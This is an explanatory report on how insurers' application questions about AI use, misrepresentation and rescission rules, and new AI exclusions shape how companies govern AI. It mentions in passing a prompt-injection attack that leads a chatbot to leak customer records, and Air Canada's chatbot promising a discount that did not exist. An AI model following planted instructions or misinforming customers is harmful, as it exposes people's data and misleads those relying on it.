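# Insurers' questions about AI use as soft governance

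## How can an insurance application influence how a company uses AI?

To buy insurance, a company completes an application (called a proposal form in Britain) that describes what it does and how it guards against losses. The insurer then decides whether to accept the risk, at what price and on what terms, a process called underwriting.

Some insurers that sell cover to businesses now ask applicants how they use AI and who oversees it. These questions can change what a company does, even though they have no force of law, because its cover depends on the answers. This kind of influence is a form of soft governance. For example, if a manager must sign a statement that staff check the AI's output before customers see it, the manager has a reason to find out whether they do.

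Four kinds of policy come up most often. Cyber insurance pays for data breaches and network outages. A company might claim on it after an attacker used hidden instructions to make its chatbot reveal customer records from a connected database. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) lists this weakness among the newer risks. Errors-and-omissions insurance, called professional indemnity insurance in Britain, covers claims that professional or technology services were faulty, such as a client's claim over legal advice that relied on cases an AI had invented. Commercial general liability insurance is the standard business policy for claims by others over injury, property damage and certain kinds of publishing and advertising, so it could cover a claim that AI-written marketing copy infringed a copyright. Directors' and officers' insurance protects a company's leaders against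 claims over how they ran it, such as a shareholder suit alleging that management overstated what the company's AI could do.

Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, says that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim and hardly at all on the technology, so one AI system can produce claims under several policies. A company can face such claims even if it doesn't build AI. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a bereavement discount that the airline did not offer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Early rulings have tended to hold the business that presents an AI's output as its own responsible for it, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026), a trade analysis.

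Insurers drafted most of these policies without AI in mind, so a policy may cover AI losses without mentioning AI, which the trade calls "silent AI". *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), an article by lawyers in Regulation Tomorrow, describes the danger. A policyholder may discover a gap in its cover only when it makes a claim, while an insurer may be carrying a risk it never priced, concentrated in the few AI developers that many of its customers rely on. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI losses. Asking about AI is a milder response that at least lets the insurer find out what it may already be covering.

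Insurers also have two older reasons for asking, moral hazard and adverse selection. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to want the most insurance. Jia and colleagues, writing for the Geneva Association, a body of insurance chief executives, think AI is prone to both because insurers can see little of how a company runs its systems. In their survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries, demand for cover was higher at businesses that used generative AI often or had suffered severe failures with it. This is consistent with adverse selection, though the survey measured stated demand rather than purchases. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers could write audits, outside certification, reporting duties or limits on AI use into the policy.

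### From form to policy

At-Bay, a US insurer of cyber and technology risks, asks 19 numbered questions in its 12-page *Tech E&O Renewal Insurance Application* (June 2026). None of them concerns AI. At-Bay asks about the applicant's revenue, its largest contracts and the sensitive records it holds, then about security: backups, monitoring software, and whether the company enforces multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity on top of a password) for email and remote access. One open question asks the applicant to describe any controls it has added in the past year.

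A senior officer must sign the form, declaring that the answers are true and complete to the best of their knowledge "after reasonable inquiry". At-Bay may make its own inquiries. If anything changes before the policy begins, the applicant must report it, and At-Bay may then change or withdraw its quote. Because this is a renewal form, a company that stays with the insurer completes it again when the policy expires.

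An insurer may use a company's answers about AI to decide whether to insure it, or to adjust the price, the limit (the most that the policy will pay) or other terms. If an answer is false, the company may lose its cover later, quite possibly after a loss.

Refusing coverage has a strong precedent in cyber insurance. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that by 2022 most insurers required multi-factor authentication before they would sell a cyber policy. The evidence for AI is weaker. Fenwick relays accounts from market participants that some insurers decline AI-related risks, while others raise premiums or scrutinize the applicant more closely. How much either response influences a company depends on the cost of the control the insurer wants and how badly the company wants the policy.

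### An invented example

Suppose a firm has a 2% chance each year of a $2 million AI loss, so its expected loss is $40,000 a year. Having staff review the AI's output before anyone relies on it would cost $50,000 a year and halve the chance of the loss. Suppose also that the policy pays the whole loss and that 60% of the premium goes to claims, with the rest covering the insurer's costs and profit. The premium is then the expected loss divided by 0.6. All these figures are invented.

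| Yearly amount | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| Premium | $66,700 | $33,300 |
| Cost of review | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total cost if insured | $66,700 | $83,300 |
| Total expected cost if uninsured | $40,000 | $70,000 |

A lower premium alone would not justify the review, because the firm would spend $50,000 to save about $33,300. Even that saving assumes the insurer knows about the review, correctly judges that it halves the risk and passes on the full saving. Few underwriters could price a control so precisely with as little loss data as Jia and colleagues describe. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the insured firm saves nothing by doing the review, which is a simple case of moral hazard.

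If the review cost only $30,000, the premium saving would cover it, but an uninsured firm would still not pay $30,000 to avoid $20,000 of expected loss. The premium saving is larger than the reduction in expected loss because the premium also covers the insurer's costs and profit, which in this example fall along with the claims.

If the insurer refuses to cover any firm without review, a firm with no other insurer faces an expected cost of $40,000 if it goes uninsured and a certain cost of about $83,300 if it complies. It will comply only if being insured is worth at least $43,300 a year to it, beyond the expected loss that the policy covers. Insurance is plainly worth that much to some firms, because their customers may require proof of cover before signing a contract, or because a single $2 million loss might put them out of business. Forrester's *Who's Responsible For Cyber Insurance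 Policy Misrepresentations?* warned that a company that became uninsurable could also lose customers' trust and some of their business.

The threat is weaker if a rival insurer offers the same policy without the condition for $66,700, because the firm would save nearly $17,000 a year by switching. The review's cost also weakens the threat, because it exceeds the insured loss the review prevents. The requirement therefore makes economic sense only if the AI's mistakes also do harm that never leads to a claim against the firm, and an insurer has no direct financial reason to consider that harm.

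### When the answer is false

Under At-Bay's wording, the application is "the basis of the contract" and forms part of the policy. The applicant agrees that At-Bay relies on the applicant's statements in issuing the policy, and that any misrepresentation, omission or concealment is a ground for rescission, which means cancelling the policy from its start. The same clauses cover every written statement the applicant supplies, including supplementary questionnaires. The form has no AI question, but an answer on a separate AI questionnaire would have the same contractual effect as an answer about passwords.

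Rescission goes further than refusing a claim, because the company also loses its protection against everything else the policy covered. International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, Illinois, went through this in 2022. Attackers had used an administrator's username and password to break into its systems in December 2020. ICS disclosed the attack when it applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber cover and said it had since improved its security, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Travelers had a separate signed statement on multi-factor authentication. According to the law firm Reed Smith's (2022) summary of the allegations, ICS had stated that it required this protection for email, remote access, servers and much else.

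The $1 million policy took effect on April 4, 2022. In May, ransomware hit an ICS server. Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall. On July 6, Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind the policy, arguing that it would never have issued the policy if it had known this.

Travelers and ICS ended the case by agreement, so no judge had to decide whether Travelers was right. On August 26 they filed an agreement that the policy was void from the start, with no cover for past, present or future claims, and that each side would pay its own legal costs. Bortnick and Meer, in *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*, date the court's order to August 30, less than five months after the cover began. Forrester's analysts had expected a judgment that would set a precedent, but an agreed order does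 not set one. Travelers said it learned the truth only after the attack. Forrester's analysts said insurers commonly rely on questionnaires in this way, often without demanding evidence or monitoring afterwards. A company deciding how carefully to answer therefore has to consider that its answers may be checked closely only once there is a large claim to pay.

Whether an insurer can undo a policy over a false answer depends on where the dispute is heard. Most of the argument is about materiality, meaning whether the truth would have made enough difference to the insurer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Misrepresentations and false warranties* lets an insurer undo a policy over a false statement in the written application if the applicant meant to deceive, or if the statement materially affects the acceptance of the risk or the hazard the insurer takes on, so even an honest mistake can be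 enough. The New York State Senate's *Representations by the insured* (2014) sets a narrower test, under which a misstatement is material only if the insurer would have refused to make that contract had it known the facts. In 2024, a federal judge in New York found that a building contractor had given Travelers false answers but declined to rule for the insurer without a trial because it had not shown that the answers were material, according to Mealey's *Judgment Denied In Travelers’ Suit Seeking To Rescind Insured Contractor’s Policy* (2024).

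Ingram (2005), in *Misrepresentations in Applications For Insurance*, sorted the other states' rules into four groups, ranging from states where any material misstatement, even an innocent one, is enough for the insurer to deny cover, to states where the insurer must prove both materiality and intent to deceive. The policyholder lawyer Skidmore (2024) points out in *5 Issues for Policyholders Pursuing Recovery Litigation To Consider* that some statutes also require a link between the false statement and the loss or risk behind the claim. Without such a requirement, a company that gave a wrong answer about a chatbot might lose its cover for a ransomware attack in which the chatbot played no part.

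Even within Illinois, it is hard to say which omissions or misstatements justify rescinding a policy. In September 2025, a federal court there rescinded the professional liability policy of Call One, a telecommunications company that had left a renewal question blank and so failed to disclose a city tax audit. According to Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled To Rescission Of Policy Based On Material Misrepresentations* (2025), the court found the underwriter's testimony that he had relied on the form too general to prove materiality, but held that any reasonable person who knew of the audit would at least have reconsidered the premium. Yet in a car insurance case summarized by the legal research service Midpage, an Illinois appeals court held that a higher premium does not by itself justify rescission.

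These rules give insurers a reason to act on the AI answers they collect. New York's statute allows evidence of how the insurer treated similar risks. If an insurer asks about human review but sells the same policy at the same price to applicants who say they have none, it would probably struggle to prove that another applicant's false "yes" was material.

British law treats careless applicants more leniently. Under the *Insurance Act 2015*, an insurer may void a business policy and keep the premium if the applicant's failure to present the risk fairly was deliberate or reckless. Otherwise, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done had it known. For example, an insurer that would have charged twice the premium may pay half the claim. The Act also abolished "basis of the contract" clauses, as Kennedys' *The Insurance Act 2015* notes, so that part of At-Bay's wording would not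 work in Britain as written.

An unclear question can also prevent an insurer from rescinding a policy. *When the Application is the Risk (of Rescission)*, advice to policyholders from the law firm Miller Nash, recounts a New York case about a question on "uncorrected fire code violations". Five witnesses understood the question in five different ways, and the insurer lost its bid to rescind. The term "artificial intelligence" could cause the same problem, since it can mean anything from a spam filter to an agent that sends emails and spends money. In Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, lawyers advise applicants to agree on a definition with the insurer, attach it to the form and date their answers, because an accurate description of a company's AI may be out of date within months.

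## What do insurers ask about AI, and how common are the questions?

On their published application forms, three US insurers of technology companies ask much less about AI than underwriters elsewhere say they want to know.

Philadelphia Indemnity (PHLY) sells these companies errors-and-omissions and cyber cover. Its seven-page *Integrated Technology E&O and Cyber Risk Renewal Application* (2025) mentions AI twice. Every applicant must estimate how much of its revenue comes from each of several dozen activities, including "Artificial Intelligence Software/Services". A later section is only for companies seeking cover for media liability or for copyright in software code. In that section, applicants that produce original content, such as advertising ideas or logos, must tick yes or no to whether they use generative AI to do so. PHLY defines neither "artificial intelligence" nor "generative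 AI".

The revenue question identifies companies that sell AI. A company that uses AI to answer customers' support requests but doesn't sell any could truthfully enter zero. It would see no other question about AI unless it wanted the media or copyright cover. PHLY also doesn't ask on this form whether anyone checks what the AI produces.

Admiral Insurance's *Admiral Technology Professional Liability Application and General Liability Application* is twice as long, and its form number suggests a date of February 2025. Admiral also asks what share of revenue the applicant earns as an "AI, Generative AI, Machine Learning Software Provider". It then asks whether the applicant uses a "chatbot or similar technology" and, if so, whether it requests users' consent. The form lists chatbots with Meta Pixel, which tracks website visitors, and session replay, which records what they do on a page, so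 Admiral's concern here seems to be privacy. A company whose chatbot promises discounts that don't exist, as Air Canada's did, could still answer that it requests consent. Admiral might still learn about that risk from two general questions about what would probably happen if the applicant's product failed and whether the applicant tests all its software before deployment.

Neither At-Bay's August 2025 renewal form nor its June 2026 edition has a question about AI. The only new questions in the 2026 form are three optional ones about virtual private networks, which staff use to reach company systems from outside. They cover whether the applicant has one, where it is hosted and which product it is. At-Bay may still ask some customers about AI in a supplementary questionnaire.

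### What underwriters want to know

Underwriters describe a longer list of questions. In Risk & Insurance's *AI Risk Is Here — and Insurers Are Learning to Write the Rules* (2026), Bryan Boyle of the insurer MSIG USA described what underwriters had begun asking at renewal. In Resilience's *The AI governance gap*, the chief underwriting officer of a US cyber insurance company described what the company looks for. The longest list, Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* (February 2026), is a British law firm's advice to insurers. It often explains what a question is for, but it doesn't show that any insurer has followed the advice.

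An underwriter needs to know what the AI does before the other answers are useful. Browne Jacobson suggests asking where a business uses AI and for which activities, to distinguish routine administration from advising clients or running critical systems. The answer also helps an underwriter predict which policy might have to pay. Resilience explains that AI in a product can lead to an errors-and-omissions claim, and AI used in hiring to an employment practices claim. Resilience also wants to know whether a company has an inventory of the AI in its own products and knows which tools its employees actually use.

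Insurers' questions about data cover two risks. First, staff may paste confidential material into a public chatbot. Sellers reports in *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* that Daniel Winn, a London cyber broker, called this insurers' core concern. Second, the data used to build or run a model may belong to someone else, which could lead to a copyright claim. Boyle said underwriters ask where data comes from and what privacy controls surround it.

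Boyle said insurers look for audit trails and for a person who can override the model. Jeff Kulikowski of Westfield Specialty, another insurer, called human review a "massive benefit", especially in medical triage and lending. But an underwriter learns little from an applicant who only confirms that someone reviews the AI's output, because the reviewer may lack the time or knowledge to catch a mistake. Some of the questions Browne Jacobson suggests are harder to give a stock answer to. For example, it suggests that insurers ask construction professionals what checks would catch an AI tool that specified two materials that are safe separately but dangerous together.

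Many companies buy their AI from someone else, so underwriters also ask about suppliers. Boyle mentioned the supplier's contractual obligations and the chance that the customer will be liable for the supplier's failure. The contract also matters because an insurer that pays a claim may try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, and most AI suppliers significantly limit their liability. Browne Jacobson points out that professional indemnity policies commonly exclude losses where the customer has signed away these recovery rights. A firm that accepted an AI supplier's standard terms could therefore be left without cover under a clause that doesn't mention AI. Browne Jacobson advises insurers that don't intend this result to add an endorsement.

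The quickest question to ask is whether a company has a written AI policy. An underwriter can learn from the answer whether anyone has decided which tools staff may use and for what, but a company can write a policy and then ignore it.

Evidence of board oversight matters most for directors' and officers' insurance. Ray Ash, also of Westfield Specialty, told Risk & Insurance that boards should discuss their AI exposures at every meeting and document their response. He also said boards were struggling to define reasonable oversight. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a July 2026 checklist for brokers, says clients may ask how much evidence of board oversight insurers expect, but leaves brokers to find the answer.

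Michael von Gablenz, who heads the AI insurance team at Munich Re, told Risk & Insurance that adding questions to questionnaires was "not sufficient" and that his team had also developed new methods of underwriting and pricing. Munich Re sells specialist AI cover based on those methods, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the shortage of loss data supports his argument.

### Lawyers' insurance in the United States and Britain

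The best evidence that insurers ask these questions comes from lawyers' professional liability insurance. The US broker EPIC surveys the insurers in this market every year. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reported that seven of 13 insurers had seen more AI-related claims over the past year. Eileen Garczynski, a principal at EPIC, said that over several earlier surveys, underwriters had called AI a concern and asked law firms about it but had not seen any claims.

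The insurers therefore began asking before they had any losses to learn from. This was sensible because claims against professionals can arrive long after the mistake, and an insurer that waited for claims before asking would have covered years of AI use it knew nothing about. But the insurers also had to choose their early questions without knowing from experience which answers were associated with losses.

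Garczynski also said that many underwriters ask supplementary questions about AI even when their application forms do not yet cover it. If she is right, published forms understate how much insurers ask about AI, and At-Bay may ask about it even though its renewal form has no questions about it.

The survey's figure of seven in 13 counts insurers, and Snape doesn't give the number or cost of the claims. Some increase was likely anyway as AI use grew. In an industry report Snape cites, 69% of legal professionals said they used generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier. The results also reflect large firms. According to Bolivar, in *AI claims reach legal malpractice market*, the 13 insurers together cover more than 80% of the Am Law 200, a ranking of the highest-earning US law firms.

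Solicitors in Britain have faced questions about AI when renewing their professional indemnity insurance. One firm owner told the Law Society Gazette in 2026 that they were astonished by how many were on that year's form. The insurer asked about policies, risk plans and how staff were using AI, and the owner was not sure they had "all the right answers".

Marc Rowson, a partner at the insurance broker Lockton, described a less demanding exercise. He told the Gazette that insurers want to know about the accuracy of the work, data security and the precautions a firm takes, but that the market is still finding out the facts. He thinks the main question is whether the firm has a risk policy, and insurers don't seem to examine its contents in detail. Both accounts can be true, since an insurer can ask many questions on a form without reading the policy. Eloise Butterworth of the consultancy HiveRisk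 expected closer scrutiny. She said that whether a policy works matters more than whether one exists, and that insurers would want to know if the firm's compliance officer had contributed to it.

Some firms would struggle even to say who is in charge of AI use. At a Law Society conference on risk and compliance, almost half of those polled in one session thought individual fee-earners were responsible for managing it, and only 24% chose the supervising or managing partner. In another poll, 14% said AI was allowed but largely unmanaged. Arjun Rohilla, of the broker Paragon, said insurers would find the results "frightening". Attendees were probably more interested in risk and compliance than most solicitors are.

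### How common are the questions?

There appears to be no published count of how many insurers ask about AI. The available accounts suggest that the practice is spreading unevenly. By April 2025 insurers were preparing to ask more about AI at future renewals, according to *Insurers to probe buyers on AI but no exclusions for now*, an article on the website of Armilla AI, a specialist AI insurer.

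Later that year, three professional bodies surveyed 16 US insurers and underwriting agencies that cover architects and engineers. According to *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025), an article from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), most underwriters said they had not yet made AI part of their underwriting criteria, but they were beginning to ask how firms supervise and review AI-assisted work. Several expected to add questions, particularly on copyright, data sources and quality control.

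British cyber insurers seem to have been slower to settle on questions. Sellers reported that Selorm Kofi Domeh, of the broker Talbot Jones, told a panel in 2026 that these insurers had no consistent set of questions about how a client uses AI. Brokers mostly had to decide which facts were material and volunteer them. Applicants have a duty to present a risk fairly, so they can't assume that AI is irrelevant just because nobody asked about it.

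The strongest claim about how common the questions are comes from India, and it is hard to substantiate. *India insurers require companies to disclose AI use for cyber insurance* (2026), from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, describes detailed questionnaires on AI tools, data handling and risk controls. It dates the news to March 19, 2026, but does not identify the original report, any insurer or any form. The Mainstream's *Indian insurers scrutinise AI use to assess cyber risk exposure* gives a similar account and also names no insurer. Insurance Business' *Three days to AI-proof* (May 2026) reports only that "some insurers" had begun asking about AI on cyber applications, which is easier to believe than a general requirement.

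Competition may be discouraging insurers from asking about AI. Resilience's underwriting chief wrote that cyber insurance had been cheap and broad for several years and that some insurers ask fewer questions to win business. Resilience would benefit if its rivals asked more, but an applicant with a choice of insurers may well prefer a shorter form.

### What the answers change

Apart from the market accounts that Fenwick relayed, there is little evidence that a company's answers about AI change its premium, its policy limit or its chance of getting cover.

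The American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC, 2025) published detailed answers from the 16 insurers of architects and engineers. Half of them ranked the applicant's annual billings as the most important factor in setting a premium. Claims history and type of practice also ranked high. Most offered discounts or other incentives for staff education, peer review or risk management programs. The Hartford gave a credit for projects that use building information modeling, a method of designing with a shared digital model, so insurers in this market do sometimes reward firms for how they work. None of the 16 mentioned AI in these answers, though the survey did not list it as an option. No insurer said that an AI policy would earn an incentive, though it might conceivably do so as part of a wider risk management program.

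Lawyers' insurers have received claims, and their prices may soon rise. EPIC (2026) announced that a majority of the insurers it surveyed planned to raise rates in 2026. Garczynski attributed the increases to the rising cost of defending claims and did not connect them with firms' answers about AI. She also told Snape that the market remained fairly stable because insurers had abundant capacity. An insurer with spare capacity has little reason to reject an otherwise good law firm because of a weak answer about AI.

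Some British cyber insurers limit what they will pay for AI losses. Winn had seen one or two set the limit at about £250,000, while others covered AI losses up to the full limit of the policy. He attributed the caps to a shortage of claims data, which an applicant can't fix by giving better answers. For India, CADE and The Mainstream report only that companies with weak AI controls "may" face higher premiums or stricter terms, and neither gives an example.

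Resilience's underwriting chief thinks most of the market has not fully priced in AI losses yet and expects terms to tighten as claims accumulate. The financial incentive to be able to give insurers better answers is still mostly a prediction.

### Why the questions are hard to answer

Even an honest company may struggle to answer correctly. Using PHLY's form as an example, lawyers from the firm Hunton argue in Law360 that without definitions, a business can't tell which of its operations count as AI. A company that sells scheduling software with one AI feature could defend putting the share of its revenue that comes from AI at 100%, 5% or zero. A broad definition would not necessarily help. For its own AI policies, Munich Re counts as AI "any statistical model, which produces an output or takes an autonomous action", which seems to include an ordinary sales forecast. The lawyers advise companies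 to agree on a definition with the insurer before answering.

A company may not know that its payroll provider or call center uses AI, and insurers often don't say whether applicants should report suppliers' use. Hunton's lawyers advise companies to make reasonable inquiries of their suppliers, report what they learn, and say plainly what they could not find out.

The company may not know how its own staff use AI either. Hunton's lawyers doubt that a risk manager can answer alone, since the personnel department may be screening job applicants with AI while a factory uses it on the production line, and they recommend consulting every part of the business. This should turn up uses that managers know about, but it is less likely to turn up employees who use a banned tool, because they have a reason to keep quiet. Resilience's underwriting chief and Butterworth both regard a ban as a warning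 sign because they think staff will use AI anyway, without guidance. A company with a ban is probably safer describing the ban and its enforcement than stating that nobody uses AI.

Hunton's lawyers recommend that companies date their answers, which should make it harder for an insurer to treat a new system as proof that an old answer was false. They add that a company should be clear about any duty to update the insurer during the policy term. PHLY's form, like At-Bay's, mentions only changes that occur before the policy begins, but Admiral Insurance requires policyholders to report material changes to their operations throughout the term. Admiral's form does not define "material change", so a company that installs a customer-service chatbot six months after buying the policy would have to decide whether it counts.

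## How do AI exclusions change the bargain?

An insurer that asks about AI can charge careful users less than careless ones, or refuse to insure the careless ones. A blanket exclusion denies both groups cover for AI losses, so the insurer gives a company no reward for checking what its AI produces.

A company whose policy excludes AI losses still has a reason to take care, because it bears those losses itself. In the earlier invented example, staff review halved a firm's 2% yearly chance of a $2 million AI loss. With an exclusion, review saves that firm an expected $20,000 a year. If an insurer covered the losses, review would save the firm nothing under a flat premium and about $33,300 under a premium that accurately reflected the lower risk. On these figures, an exclusion encourages more care than cover from an insurer that never asks about AI use, but less than cover from one that asks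 and prices the risk accurately.

This assumes the firm could pay for the loss. A firm with only $500,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so review would save it about $5,000 a year, and the people it harmed might go largely unpaid. The firm must also know that the exclusion exists. Fenwick warns policyholders that insurers sometimes narrow AI cover by revising definitions and base forms, without adding a conspicuous exclusion.

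### What the exclusions remove

Most US insurers build their commercial general liability policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional endorsements on generative AI, whose text PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduced. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. The last category includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. CG 40 48 removes cover for that category only. CG 35 08 applies to a separate policy that covers injury and damage from a business's products or finished work.

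All three exclusions define generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning system that has learned from data and can "create content or responses". Verisk drew on definitions from government sources and the association of US state insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article by Big I, a trade association for insurance agents. The word "responses" could extend the definition to systems that few people would call generative AI, since a fraud filter that labels a payment suspicious arguably creates a response. The wording also doesn't specify whose AI it covers, so a supplier's system may count. In Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, presenters who had studied insurers' filings predicted a "broad sweep" once claims arrive.

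The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies (the last cover claims over the management of employee benefit plans). The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity", as quoted by Big I. It also removes cover for a company's failure to identify AI content from someone else, and for claims over the company's own AI policies and procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

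Under a directors' and officers' policy with this exclusion, leaders would probably not be covered against a shareholder suit alleging that they adopted weak AI controls. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, quotes another part of the wording, on an insured's "statements, disclosures, or representation". This part seems aimed at suits alleging that a company exaggerated what its AI could do. An underwriter who has excluded both kinds of suit has little financial reason to ask how the board oversees AI.

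The law firm Hunton's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* (2024) criticizes a third wording, an endorsement from an unnamed US insurer that excludes content made for a third party using "generative artificial intelligence". It defines that term as "content created through the use of any artificial intelligence application, tool, engine, or platform". With that definition substituted, the exclusion applies to content created using content created using AI, and the endorsement never explains what AI is. US courts generally read an ambiguous exclusion in the policyholder's favor, so this drafting may hurt the insurer more than its customers.

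Other insurers have filed their own AI exclusions. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia. Philadelphia is presumably PHLY, whose application asks some customers whether they use generative AI to produce content. If so, PHLY both asks about AI and has an exclusion available.

### One advertisement, several exclusions

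If an employee asks a chatbot to draft an advertisement and the result uses a rival's trademark, the ISO endorsements would probably change nothing, because the standard general liability policy already excludes trademark infringement. If the advertisement instead copies the rival's copyrighted text, the standard policy would normally cover the claim, and an AI exclusion could remove that cover.

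| Exclusion | Policy it changes | Likely effect on the copyright claim |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Removes cover |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Removes cover |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | None, since this policy covers only injury and damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', errors-and-omissions, fiduciary | Removes any cover that an advertising agency had under its errors-and-omissions policy |
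| The endorsement Hunton criticized | Apparently professional services | Removes cover only if the business made the advertisement for a client |

The ISO wording applies the same way whether or not anyone checked the advertisement, so a company that had a lawyer review every line is in the same position as one that published the chatbot's first draft.

The hardest disputes will probably concern work that AI only partly produced. For example, an employee might rewrite a chatbot's headline, while a freelance designer supplies the text that infringes. ISO's endorsements set no minimum share of AI involvement. Matt Levin, head of research at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, says in Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor that uses AI for a single estimate could lose cover if that estimate contributes to a later claim.

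No leading court decision has settled how to read these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there had not yet been a bellwether case. She expected the first disputes to concern errors-and-omissions and directors' and officers' policies. In December, Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, still described such disputes as something the new wordings could cause.

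Until courts rule, an exclusion may also discourage good record-keeping. Underwriters say they want audit trails of what AI systems did. If a policy excludes AI losses, the same records could help the insurer prove that AI was involved and refuse the claim.

### How many policies carry them?

Nobody appears to know how AI exclusions change the bargain. The available figures mostly count filings, in which an insurer submits policy wording to a state regulator so that it can use that wording. In a November opinion article, *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, Phillips (2026) wrote that more than 60 US property and casualty insurance groups had filed to adopt AI exclusions and that some had not put them into effect, but gave no source for the figure.

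Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level filing records through July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, according to Rosanes. An insurer that files the same exclusion in 40 states can create 40 records, so the total is a poor measure of how many insurers are involved and a worse measure of how many customers are. An insurer may use wording that is in force, but the ISO endorsements are optional, so it can attach them to every policy, a few or none. The count also leaves out most of the surplus lines market, where insurers write unusual risks and generally don't have to file their wording, so exclusions may be more common there than the filings indicate.

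State regulators approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover to companies that lose it elsewhere, predicted to Big I that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's AI exclusions immediately. Later accounts suggest a slower start. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* described one of them, CG 40 47, as "beginning to appear" on policies. It also said a gap in cover could affect whether a construction company meets its contracts or qualifies to bid, so an exclusion may deprive a company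 of work even if its AI never causes a loss.

By May 2026, brokers had seen some sweeping AI exclusions on professional liability policies for lawyers, architects and medical facilities, but most policies still didn't mention AI, according to Insurance Insider US's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*. One underwriter had seen no exclusions for financial firms, because insurers were still asking whether those firms used AI only internally or in work that reached customers. A source at a large broker said insurers were wary of damaging long relationships by adding a broad exclusion without first understanding what coverage it would remove.

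Those accounts suggest how exclusions could strengthen AI questions. An underwriter could offer to leave CG 40 47 off the policy if the applicant shows that staff review AI-written material. That would give the applicant a clear reason to introduce and document such review. *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026), by the law firm Haynes Boone, encourages policyholders to bargain. It is unclear whether insurers commonly drop exclusions in return for better controls, and a small business with a standard policy may never speak to an underwriter.

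### The case for excluding AI, and the objections

Insurers have little loss history to use in pricing AI risks, and one fault can cause many losses at once. Lyons gives the example of an AI vision system that inspects goods on a production line. A tired human inspector might miss one bad unit, but a miscalibrated system could pass an entire defective run and produce thousands of identical claims. Lam defends exclusions on grounds of stability. He told Insurance Journal that if underwriters can't exclude an exposure they haven't priced, they might refuse the customer altogether. A restaurant, for example, would probably rather have a general liability policy that excludes AI than have no cover when a customer slips on its floor.

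The argument for exclusions is strongest for failures at the few companies that supply most AI models. Three suppliers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) on how to make AI agents insurable. If one of their models failed, thousands of insured businesses could have claims in the same week. Better answers on an application wouldn't solve this, since even a careful business can't prevent its supplier's failure. Trout and colleagues want much more AI insurance, but they too recommend that insurers exclude losses from upstream model failures for now.

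That reasoning supports a narrow exclusion, and critics mainly object to broad ones. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer said that AI is often just a new element in a familiar risk and would be impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss. For example, if a delivery driver following an AI-planned route hits a cyclist, an insurer that excludes AI would have to decide whether the crash was an AI loss or an ordinary road accident.

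Doyle also pointed to "very limited claim activity to date". Insurers can cite the same fact as a reason for caution, because few claims mean little data. Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in broad cover, but Studer's point about causation doesn't depend on that interest.

Policyholders' lawyers worry about overlapping exclusions. Fenwick notes that a company's policies may each carry a different AI exclusion, so that none fully covers the loss. It suggests that larger companies consider filling the gaps with a captive, an insurer that a company owns and uses to insure itself. Small firms have fewer options. Rosanes reported that Trades Coverage found no standalone product from a state-licensed insurer that would replace the cover contractors lose. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when insurers removed cyber losses from general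 liability policies.

Competition may limit exclusions more than these arguments do. McMullin told Insurance Journal that aggressive wording could make a policy less attractive and that some insurers might prefer to cover AI for an extra premium.

### What insurers stop learning

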